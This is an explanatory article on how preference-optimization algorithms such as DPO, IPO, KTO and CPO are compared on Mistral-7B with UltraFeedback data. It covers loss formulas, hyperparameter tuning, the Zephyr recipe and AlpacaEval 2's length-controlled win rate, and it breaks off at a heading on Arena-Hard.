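# Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback as the standard test bed for preference optimization algorithms

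## Preference optimization and what a fair comparison must hold fixed

Preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, so that the model becomes more likely to produce responses like the better one. Since 2023 researchers have published dozens of algorithms for it and have mostly compared them in one experimental setting. They take Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters from Mistral AI (later also Meta's Llama-3-8B), and train it on UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated responses. They then report how often another language model judges its answers better than those of a fixed opponent model on two sets of test questions, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. A new algorithm that scores a few points above the older ones counts as an improvement, although other differences between the training runs could also produce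 such a gain.

### From pretraining to preference pairs

Developers usually build a chat model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on example conversations and produces the SFT model, which answers questions instead of merely continuing them. Preference optimization then trains the SFT model on comparisons between responses instead of examples. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a practical reason for the third stage, which is that judgements of which response is better are often easier to collect than expert answers.

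A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a better response $y_w$ and a worse response $y_l$ (for "winning" and "losing"). A person or another model judges which response is better; for UltraFeedback, GPT-4 did this. The pair records which response won but not by how much.

To learn from such verdicts, an algorithm needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good the response is, and sets the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ at

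$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing.

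### The DPO loss

Before 2023 the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), used these rewards in two steps. Developers first trained a separate reward model on the pairs. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the language model's responses, minus a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

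Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities for responses differ, and $\beta$ (beta) sets the strength of the penalty on that difference.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) replaces both steps with one. The objective above has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then divides by a normalizing sum $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned this solution around to express the reward in terms of the model:

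$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

with $\pi^*$ for the best model. Nobody can cheaply compute $Z(x)$, which runs over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference of their rewards. What remains is the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

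$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ with its subscript means the average over all pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the response $y$ after the prompt $x$. That probability is a product over tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens and typically a large negative number. The difference $\Delta(y)$ is how much training has raised or lowered that logarithm. DPO variants change this formula. SimPO, for instance, drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the response's length.

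A single pair with invented numbers makes the loss concrete.

| Response | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better ($y_w$) | −120 | −115 | +5 |
| Worse ($y_l$) | −110 | −125 | −15 |

The gap between the two changes is 5 − (−15) = 20. With beta at 0.1, the number inside $\sigma$ is 2, so $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88 and the loss is −log 0.88 = 0.127. With beta at 0.01, the number is 0.2, so $\sigma(0.2)$ is 0.55 and the loss is 0.598. Before training, the two models are identical, so the gap is zero and the loss is log 2 = 0.693 for any beta.

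So the same model, on the same pair, has finished most of its work at one beta and barely begun it at the other. To bring the loss down to 0.127 at beta 0.01, the gap would have to reach 200. The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each update, behaves accordingly. It weights every pair by $\sigma$ of the negative of the number above, which is 0.5 at the start. At a gap of 20 that weight has fallen to 0.12 for beta 0.1, but only to 0.45 for beta 0.01, so training goes on pushing the two responses apart almost as hard as in the beginning. This is why a smaller beta lets the model move further from the reference model. (The gradient also contains beta as a plain factor, but Adam, a common optimizer that rescales updates by the recent size of the gradient, largely cancels it.)

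The best beta has to be found by experiment. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for a summarization task. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that on Mistral-7B a smaller beta could raise the AlpacaEval 2 score even though the model drifted further from the reference model, and they suspect that staying close to a weak reference model has little value. In some other settings, they found that a large beta did better. A paper that runs DPO only at the original default of 0.1 may therefore report a weaker DPO result than one that also tries 0.01.

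The loss depends only on the gap, a property that has motivated some of the variants. If the better response in the example had instead fallen from −120 to −125 and the worse one from −110 to −135, the gap would still be 20 and the loss the same, although the model would now be *less* likely to write the better response than before training. Lambert lists this among DPO's core issues in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, but adds that its practical effect is not well understood. There are therefore reasons to try other losses, and the comparisons are supposed to settle whether they help.

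### Learning rate, epochs, batches and seeds

Besides beta, which is part of the loss, every training run has other settings. The learning rate sets how much each update changes the model's weights. The batch size is the number of pairs used in one update, and an epoch is one full pass through the data. With about 64,000 pairs and a batch size of 128, one epoch is about 500 updates. The seed initializes the random number generator, which determines, for example, the order of the pairs.

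The learning rate needs the most scrutiny. Lambert recalls that DPO caught on only after researchers worked out that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. Meng and colleagues settled on one batch size and one epoch for all the methods they compared, but tuned the learning rate separately for each, between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, because the best value varied by method and strongly affected the scores.

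Two training runs that differ only in their random seed end with different weights and different scores, and the spread between those scores shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports standard deviations for DPO on school mathematics problems of 0.6 percentage points over three seeds for a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 2.0 points over only two seeds for one with 3 billion. Identical scores across seeds are a reason to check the code. Li's first runs showed no variation because the training software did not pass the seed to the component that shuffles the data, so supposedly independent runs were copies of one another.

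### Who wrote the responses

In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the SFT model itself writes both responses in each pair, though they expected that people would want to reuse public datasets. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO does not depend on how the responses were generated, so another model can write them. UltraFeedback's original pairs are a fixed set written by other models. *DCRM* (2025), which sorts preference datasets by the origin of their responses, points out that these pairs were built without regard to the model being trained.

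Fixed pairs make algorithms easier to compare because every team can train every method on identical data. But a model may then train on responses it would seldom have written. When the original SFT model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues proposed first fine-tuning the starting model on the preferred responses, which partly addresses this problem.

The alternative is to sample new responses from the model about to be trained, as Meng and colleagues did in half of their experiments. For each UltraFeedback prompt, the starting model wrote five responses, a small ranking model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the pair. They did this once, before training, so the pairs match the model less closely as it changes. Online methods keep sampling during training. Self-generated pairs make papers harder to compare because the data depend on the starting model and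 the ranking model. Two teams that both report training on "UltraFeedback" may have only the prompts in common.

### Benchmarking an algorithm instead of a model

To show that one preference optimization algorithm is better than another, an experimenter has to show that changing only the loss causes the score to rise. This requires holding fixed the starting model, the data, the amount of training, the tuning budget (the number of hyperparameter combinations tried before reporting the best) and the scoring method. These controls are unnecessary when the aim is only to find the highest-scoring model, because developers may then use better data, a larger network or more computing time to win.

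Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, studied this problem for optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into updates. They argue that most training algorithms are only templates. Running DPO, for example, requires choosing a beta and a learning rate, so the rule for choosing those values is in effect part of the algorithm. To show how much the rule matters, they tuned one optimizer, AdamW, over two plausible ranges of settings, one wholly inside the other, with 20 trials for each. On a standard image-recognition task, the narrow search typically ended at an error rate of 23.3% and the wide one at 24.3%.

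Small details of the setup can also reverse a ranking. In another of their experiments, an optimizer called Nesterov beat AdamW on small images, with 3.8% error against 4.1%. After the team changed one spacing parameter in the last part of the network, Nesterov's error rose to 7.3%, while AdamW's was 4.2%. Raising Nesterov's learning rate gradually at the start of training brought its error back to 3.8%, again lower than AdamW's.

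Dahl and colleagues built a competition, AlgoPerf, around these lessons. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), which analyzes the results, describes the rules: tasks and hardware are fixed, and tuning follows one of two explicit sets of limits. Researchers who propose a new training method rarely work under such rules. They usually choose the settings for both their own method and its competitors. Dahl and colleagues call this a conflict of interest, and it can bias a result even when everyone acts in good faith.

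Equal tuning effort is a fairer standard than identical settings, because the same setting can have a different effect in each loss. DPO's beta multiplies a sum over all the tokens of a response, whereas SimPO's multiplies an average per token, so Meng and colleagues searched 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO and 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO. Li's comparison leans toward identical settings, with one learning rate of 10⁻⁶ throughout, so that only the loss computation differs. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) came close to equal effort by trying at least six betas and four learning rates for each method. Even under this standard, when one loss has an extra constant to tune, researchers must choose between giving that method more runs and giving it a coarser search.

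Two equally good losses can thus end up with different scores in several ways:

- The runs start from different models. ORPO's designers meant their loss to work without a separate SFT stage, yet Meng and colleagues got better results from it when they started from the same SFT model as the other methods.
- The pairs differ. Meng and colleagues improved their scores markedly by using a stronger model to rank the self-generated responses.
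- One method trains for more epochs, or at a learning rate that happens to suit it better.
- One method has more attempts. Suppose that all settings are equally good and that chance moves each score by a standard deviation of one point. The best of four runs will then land about 1.0 point too high on average, and the best of twenty about 1.9, if the experimenter selects on the same scores that the paper reports.
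- Too few settings or seeds stand behind the ranking. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of control tasks rather than language, found that the choice of hyperparameters moved results more than the seed did, and that a search often finds strong settings well before it yields a stable ranking of algorithms.
- The code differs. The original experiments with KTO, another variant, used the optimizer RMSProp, and Meng and colleagues ran it with Adam.
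- The scoring rewards something other than quality. The judge, the opponent model and the randomness with which the tested model writes its answers all affect a win rate, and so can length: Meng and colleagues suspected that Arena-Hard favoured the variant CPO, which sometimes beat SimPO there, because its responses were on average 50% longer.

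## The Zephyr recipe of 2023 and its first reuse as a test bed

The test bed began as the training recipe for one chat model, Zephyr-7B. A team at Hugging Face, which runs the main public repository of open models and datasets, released the model in October 2023, having built it from Mistral-7B with SFT and then DPO. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) call the method distillation because stronger models supplied all the training material and no person wrote or rated a response. The team wanted to build a good small chat model. They did not compare DPO with other losses under equal conditions, nor did they choose their settings with such a comparison in mind.

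### From UltraChat to the SFT model

For the SFT stage, the team used UltraChat, 1.47 million dialogues that GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated on 30 topics. When first trained on the whole collection, the model made capitalization mistakes and opened its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team therefore corrected the capitalization, which was wrong in about 5% of the data, and filtered out unhelpful replies. This left about 200,000 dialogues, now called UltraChat-200k.

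Training ran for one epoch at a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ with 512 examples per batch.

### How four ratings become one pair

UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts. Four models, from a pool that included Claude, Falcon and Llama, answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored every answer on criteria such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. DPO needs pairs, so Tunstall and colleagues reduced the four answers to two. They averaged each answer's scores and took the answer with the highest mean as the better response ("chosen" in the dataset). For the worse response ("rejected"), they picked one of the other three at random.

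Suppose the four answers have mean scores of 8.5, 8.0, 6.0 and 3.5. The 8.5 answer always wins, and the loser is picked at random from the other three, so the average gap is about 2.7 points. Always picking the lowest-scored answer would make it 5. Tunstall and colleagues chose the loser at random because they wanted more varied pairs and a harder task for DPO. If the loser were always the worst answer, the model could presumably learn to recognize many losers by crude faults and would get little training in telling a good answer from a slightly better one.

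The random rule also has a drawback, because it can pair answers with close scores. GPT-4's preference for an 8.5 answer over an 8.0 answer may be a mistake, but DPO initially gives it the same weight as a clear preference.

### Settings and cost of the DPO stage

The DPO runs lasted one to three epochs, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a batch size of 32. They used a beta of 0.1, which is DPO's original default and the only value the team reports. The released model had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. Each DPO epoch is about 2,000 updates, for a total of about 6,000.

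Each experiment typically took two to four hours on 16 A100s (Nvidia data-centre processors), or 32 to 64 processor-hours. Using fixed pairs of responses helped keep the computation low, because the model did not have to generate any during training.

### The scores and what each stage contributed

Tunstall and colleagues relied mainly on two chat benchmarks. MT-Bench has 160 questions in eight subjects. The model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 rates the answers from 1 to 10. The first version of AlpacaEval has 805 questions, and GPT-4 decides whether the model's answer beats that of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

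Zephyr-7B scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, higher than any other open 7B model in the comparison and higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat (6.86), but below GPT-3.5 Turbo (7.94) and GPT-4 (8.99). On AlpacaEval, it won 90.6% of comparisons, with a standard error of about one point. GPT-3.5 Turbo (89.4%) and Claude 2 (91.4%) had similar win rates, although both were well ahead of Zephyr on MT-Bench. Win rates can hardly separate good models when most of them beat the opponent about 90% of the time, and AlpacaEval 2 later introduced a stronger opponent. Tunstall and colleagues warned that GPT-4 as a judge favours long answers and models distilled from it, and that Zephyr was much weaker than the proprietary models in mathematics and coding.

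To see which stages mattered, they trained Mistral-7B in four other ways. The last row below is the released model.

| Training of Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only, one epoch | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT only, one epoch | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |
| SFT, then three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6 |

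Without SFT, DPO failed badly. The model often gave a sensible answer and then kept printing the markers that separate speakers, because it had not learned the chat format. Training the model to imitate the best UltraFeedback answers lowered both scores, which suggests that the useful information lay in the contrast between better and worse answers.

Tunstall and colleagues describe the gain from adding DPO after SFT as large on both benchmarks. The table supports this only for MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, one epoch of DPO added 0.4 points, and both scores have a standard error of 1.2. The clear AlpacaEval gain came with further epochs.

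After one epoch of DPO, the model already ranked the better response higher in every training pair. Tunstall and colleagues took this as a sign of strong overfitting, meaning that the model had memorized its training data. Overfitting is usually a reason to stop training, but further epochs did not harm the chat scores, and the best model was trained for three. The one exception was when DPO started from an SFT model trained for more than one epoch, in which case longer DPO lowered the scores. The model could keep changing because the DPO loss never reaches zero, but it is less clear why this should improve the answers.

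### Lambert on the learning rate and the data

In *RLHF progress*, a November post in his newsletter Interconnects, Zephyr co-author Nathan Lambert attributed much of DPO's sudden success to the learning rate. Practitioners commonly start from 3 × 10⁻⁴, and Zephyr's value is 600 times lower, which he called "low to the extent of confusion for many ML practitioners". Lambert's other employer, the Allen Institute for AI, copied Zephyr's DPO settings for the 70B Tülu 2, a Llama 2 model ten times Zephyr's size, and the first run succeeded.

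The learning rate also affected early verdicts on DPO. In the December Interconnects post *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, Lambert discussed an Nvidia comparison in which PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, slightly outperformed DPO. Nvidia had run DPO at a learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶, 18 times Zephyr's. Lambert considered this high compared with more successful DPO runs and called the result inconclusive.

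Lambert also suspected that something in UltraFeedback "nudges DPO along", and in December he was still asking whether the dataset happened to suit the algorithm. If it does, an algorithm's rank on UltraFeedback may not carry over to other data. One possible reason is that GPT-4 rated the training pairs and also judged the answers on both chat benchmarks. A model that learns GPT-4's preferences from the pairs will then score higher on the benchmarks, which Lambert considered a form of contamination that is hard to measure. As one would expect, Tülu 2's AlpacaEval score rose by 5 points in the first epoch of DPO, 4 in the second and only marginally in the third. Lambert doubted whether such gains meant that the model was changing in the way its developers wanted.

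He was also sceptical about the choice of epochs. He wrote that many people would regard the MT-Bench differences between Zephyr's training lengths as noise, and that research labs commonly picked the highest score quickly. The rise from 7.00 to 7.34 is therefore weak evidence for three epochs. The AlpacaEval gain of 4.5 points is better evidence, since it is almost three times the combined standard error, but that error reflects only the choice of questions and not the variation between training runs.

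Some questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, had leaked into UltraFeedback's prompts, so both Zephyr and Tülu 2 had trained on them. The Allen Institute soon released a version of the dataset without these prompts. Argilla, a data company, released another version that combined GPT-4's scores differently, which can change which response in a pair is preferred.

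### Why other teams could copy it

Anyone could download Mistral-7B's weights and the processed versions of UltraChat and UltraFeedback. Hugging Face later released the Zephyr code in the alignment-handbook, its public collection of training scripts and settings, on November 10, 2023, according to a copy of the release notes on Ecosyste.ms. The SFT model was also public, so other teams could skip the first stage and start DPO from the same weights.

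Replacing the loss took little work. Lambert estimates that DPO adds only four to six lines of code to an existing training program. TRL, the library the handbook is built on, soon offered IPO as an alternative. Because runs took a few hours, a university group with a handful of large processors could test a new idea in a day. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert recalls that Zephyr and Tülu 2 "opened the floodgates" for such research.

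ORPO's designers were among the early users of this test bed. One of them reports in *Reference-free Monolitic Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO)* that they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback without a separate SFT stage and compared the result with Zephyr on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Because Zephyr was also trained on 200,000 UltraChat dialogues, a difference in score could not show which loss was better.

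### Hugging Face's scan of beta values

On January 18, 2024, Hugging Face published a comparison of DPO and two variants, IPO and KTO, designed to isolate the effect of the loss function. The blog post *Preference Tuning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization Methods* accompanied it.

IPO comes from Google DeepMind researchers who argued that DPO is prone to overfitting. DPO always gains by widening the gap between the two responses. IPO instead sets a target for the gap and penalizes any distance from it, whether the gap is too small or too large:

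$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\Big(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

The constant is $\tau$ in the IPO paper, and Hugging Face's script sets it through the same beta option as for DPO. The target gap is 50 at a beta of 0.01, 5 at 0.1, and about 0.6 at 0.9. If a pair's gap has reached 20, IPO training would keep widening it at a beta of 0.01 but shrink it at 0.1 or 0.9.

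KTO needs only a label for each response, desirable or undesirable, rather than pairs of responses. It rewards the model for raising $\beta\Delta(y)$ above a reference level on desirable responses and for lowering it below that level on undesirable ones. The reference level depends on how far the model has drifted overall. Hugging Face ran a version for paired data.

The handbook's recipe, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, specifies two setups. The first pairs Zephyr's SFT model with UltraFeedback, and the second pairs OpenHermes-2.5, a chat model from outside Hugging Face, with preference data from the OpenOrca collection. In each setup, the script runs all three losses at ten betas (0.01, and 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1), for a total of 60 runs across both setups. Only the loss and the beta change within a setup, and each loss gets the same number of runs. The second setup partly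 addresses Lambert's worry about UltraFeedback, although it changes the model and the data together.

The designers included 0.01 because they had found that such a small value "can be effective" in certain configurations. So within three months of Zephyr's release, people at the same company had reason to think that its beta of 0.1 was not always best. But their grid was poorly suited to exploring this, because eight of its ten values lie above 0.1 and none lies between 0.01 and 0.1, the range in which Meng and colleagues later tuned DPO.

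The learning rate stayed fixed throughout, so a loss that needed a different one was at a disadvantage at every beta. Varying the learning rate too would have taken a lot of compute, since three further rates would have meant 240 runs.

### Four losses and three starting points

In April 2024, Saeidi, Verma and Baral of Arizona State University used the recipe for a broader comparison in *Insights into Alignment*. They trained models with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested them on 13 benchmarks. CPO drops the reference model, compares the log-probabilities of the two responses directly, and adds an SFT term for the better one.

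They repeated this from three starting points: Zephyr's SFT model, the pretrained Mistral-7B, and Mistral's own chat model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each run lasted one epoch and took five to eight hours on six A100s. The table below shows some of the results. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the SFT column is for a model with supervised fine-tuning alone.

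| Starting model and benchmark | SFT | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr's SFT model, GSM8K | 26.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 | 34.7 | 27.9 |
| Zephyr's SFT model, MMLU | 60.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 59.1 |
| Pretrained Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 26.8 | 36.0 | 19.9 | 42.2 | 34.2 |
| Pretrained Mistral-7B, MMLU | 60.9 | 63.1 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 37.7 | 33.6 | 38.1 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
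| Mistral-7B-Instruct, MT-Bench | 7.47 | 7.51 | 7.60 | 7.51 | 7.08 |

In Saeidi and colleagues' experiments, KTO beats DPO on GSM8K by 4.1 points when training starts from Zephyr's SFT model and by 6.1 points when it starts from the pretrained model. Both gaps exceed the spread that Li found between seeds, though Li measured it on smaller models. When training starts from Mistral-7B-Instruct, CPO is slightly ahead on GSM8K, IPO has the best MT-Bench score, and KTO only ties with DPO there. The results therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that KTO consistently outperforms the other methods from all three starting points.

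The paper also understates DPO's average on the seven reasoning benchmarks. For training that starts from Zephyr's SFT model, it lists an average of 65.64 for DPO, below both KTO (68.83) and SFT alone (66.09), but DPO's seven scores in the same table average 68.29. The listed figure is identical to DPO's average on the question-answering benchmarks, so it is probably a copying error. With the correct average, DPO comes second, half a point behind KTO, and it beats KTO by almost four points on the science test ARC.

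The comparison also complicates the Zephyr team's finding that SFT must come first. On MT-Bench, KTO and CPO without SFT roughly matched the SFT model, while DPO and IPO fell short of it. On GSM8K and MMLU, DPO did better when it started from the pretrained model than from the SFT model. Missing the chat format evidently hurts performance more in conversation than in short test answers.

The TruthfulQA results need more caution. All four methods raised the score of Mistral-7B-Instruct by 14 to 19 points over SFT, which Saeidi and colleagues attribute to starting from an instruction-tuned model. If their copy of UltraFeedback still contained TruthfulQA questions, contamination may explain part of the gain. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the same data changed the score of Zephyr's SFT model by less than 2.5 points.

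Saeidi and colleagues also found that, starting from Zephyr's SFT model, every method reached its best MT-Bench score with only 1,000 to 10,000 pairs, whereas Zephyr had done best with three passes through the full dataset. They kept Zephyr's learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ but cut the batch size from 32 to 8, so one epoch took about 7,900 updates instead of 2,000. Even so, their best runs made at most 1,250 updates, compared with Zephyr's 6,000. Lambert's warning about noise in MT-Bench applies to both findings.

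They also kept Zephyr's beta of 0.1 for all four losses, so their experiment cannot show how sensitive any loss is to beta. The same value also has different effects across the losses. In IPO, it sets the target gap to 5. In CPO, which has no reference model, it multiplies the difference between two raw log-probabilities. If the better response starts at a log-probability of −120 and the worse one at −110, CPO begins with −1 inside $\sigma$, while DPO would begin with zero. Longer responses can make the difference much larger. KTO's advantage on GSM8K may therefore come from its loss, or from a beta that suited it better than it suited the other methods.

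## How AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard produce a score

The first comparisons of preference optimization algorithms used MT-Bench and the original AlpacaEval. In the spring of 2024, researchers began to replace them with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Both newer benchmarks report a win rate against a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval 2 also corrects the win rate for answer length, but the original version of Arena-Hard does not.

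### Why MT-Bench lost ground

In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates each answer without comparing it to another model's, and its ratings of good models all fall within a narrow part of the 10-point scale. When Meng and colleagues trained Mistral's released chat model with nine different losses, GPT-4 scored the starting model and all nine trained models between 7.5 and 7.8. They suspected that such small differences were random, since the benchmark has only 80 questions (each with a follow-up) and rates every answer on its own.

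*From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) measured how well three benchmarks distinguish between models. It was published by LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, a website where people put the same question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS computed 95% confidence intervals for the scores of 20 leading models on each benchmark, and defined separability as the share of model pairs whose intervals did not overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the 190 pairs, AlpacaEval 2 separated 83.2%, and Arena-Hard, which LMSYS introduced in the same post, separated 87.4%.

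These figures come from models as different as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 Chat. Two copies of Mistral-7B that differ only in their training loss are much more alike, so a benchmark can separate most of the 190 pairs and still fail to separate DPO from a variant. High separability also doesn't mean a benchmark measures quality, because counting the words in each answer would separate many models very well.

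### How AlpacaEval 2 reaches a raw win rate

AlpacaEval 2 keeps the 805 prompts of the first version, chosen to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model. Most of the prompts are short and simple. GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) is both the opponent model and the judge.

PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page describes the procedure. For each prompt, the judge sees both answers in random order. The software records the probability that the judge assigns to each verdict, rather than just a win or a loss. If the judge gives the tested model's answer a 40% chance of being better, the prompt contributes 0.4. The raw win rate is the average over all 805 prompts, times 100. A run takes a few minutes and costs less than $10.

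AlpacaEval checked its judges against four human votes on each of about 650 pairs of answers. The GPT-4 judge from the first version agreed with the majority vote 69.2% of the time, and a single person agreed with the majority of the others 65.7% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority 62.2% of the time. Length alone therefore predicts human votes almost as well as another person does, and a model can raise its win rate by writing longer answers.

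In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much an answer's level of detail affects its win rate. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to answer "with as much detail as possible", it beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time. When they told it to be as concise as possible, its win rate fell to 22.9%.

### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues therefore asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. Nobody can observe this directly, so they estimate it with a regression, a formula that they fit to the judge's actual preferences. It predicts the probability that the tested model $m$ beats the opponent model $b$ on prompt $x$:

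$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big).$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. The first term is the overall difference in strength between the two models. In the second, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference over all prompts. Because tanh is nearly linear around zero and levels off at 1 and −1, making a long answer even longer has less and less effect. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the judge in this pairing. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt for the opponent model, and the $\psi$ values measure how strongly each model's results depend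 on that difficulty.

The developers first estimated the 805 values of $\gamma_x$ jointly from all the models on the leaderboard, then froze them. For each new model, the software fits only the remaining coefficients, so adding a model never changes the older scores.

To get the length-controlled (LC) win rate, the software sets the length difference to zero. Since tanh(0) is 0, the middle term drops out:

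$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\Big].$$

Here is an invented example with three prompts, a model term of −1.5 and a length coefficient of 1.

| Prompt | Prompt term | Length difference, in units of $s$ | Length term | Predicted win rate, actual lengths | Predicted win rate, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
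| A | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.76 | 44.1% | 26.9% |
| B | 0 | +0.5 | +0.46 | 26.2% | 18.2% |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.46 | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| Average | | | | 26.0% | 19.0% |

For prompt A, the sum with the length term is −1.5 + 0.76 + 0.5 = −0.24, and $\sigma(-0.24)$ gives the tested model a 44.1% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −1.0 and the chance drops to 26.9%. On prompt C, the tested model wrote the shorter answer, so removing the term raises its predicted chance of winning. Overall, the model loses 7 points because its answers were mostly longer than the opponent's.

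After the correction, a model compared with itself still has a win rate of exactly 50%, and swapping the two models still turns a score of 30% into 70%.

The correction moved some models substantially on the real leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus, which writes fairly short answers, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. A Mistral-7B model that Snorkel had trained with DPO wrote answers almost twice as long and fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. In general, the models that lost the most places were open ones that had gone through RLHF, as one would expect if their training had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. The correction can also reverse the order of two algorithms. In one of Meng and colleagues' settings, CPO leads DPO by 3.9 points on the raw win rate but trails it by 3.0 points on the LC win rate.

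Length still matters somewhat. In the experiment with GPT-4 Turbo, the detailed answers now score 51.6% and the concise ones 41.9%. Part of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, because a very concise answer can leave out something useful.

Dubois and colleagues also tried to cheat their own metric. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were clearly better than the opponent's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the LC win rate was 25.9%, because a plain regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted far more wins at equal length. They then added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient small, which lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate. Other researchers have since obtained high scores on such benchmarks from answers with no relevant content.

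Even in ordinary use, the length correction can remove some real quality from the score. The regression estimates the length coefficient by comparing prompts on which a model's responses are longer with prompts on which they are shorter. If the responses are longer mainly when they contain more useful content, the regression will attribute some of that quality to length.

The main evidence for the LC win rate is its agreement with Chatbot Arena. Over 38 models, Dubois and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94 for the raw win rate, though the improvement could still be chance (p = 0.07). But those models range from weak to very strong, so the correlation could be high even if the LC win rate often misranks models of similar strength. On the 20 leading models, the Arena-Hard team measured a correlation of 0.92.

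### How Arena-Hard builds its prompts and its score

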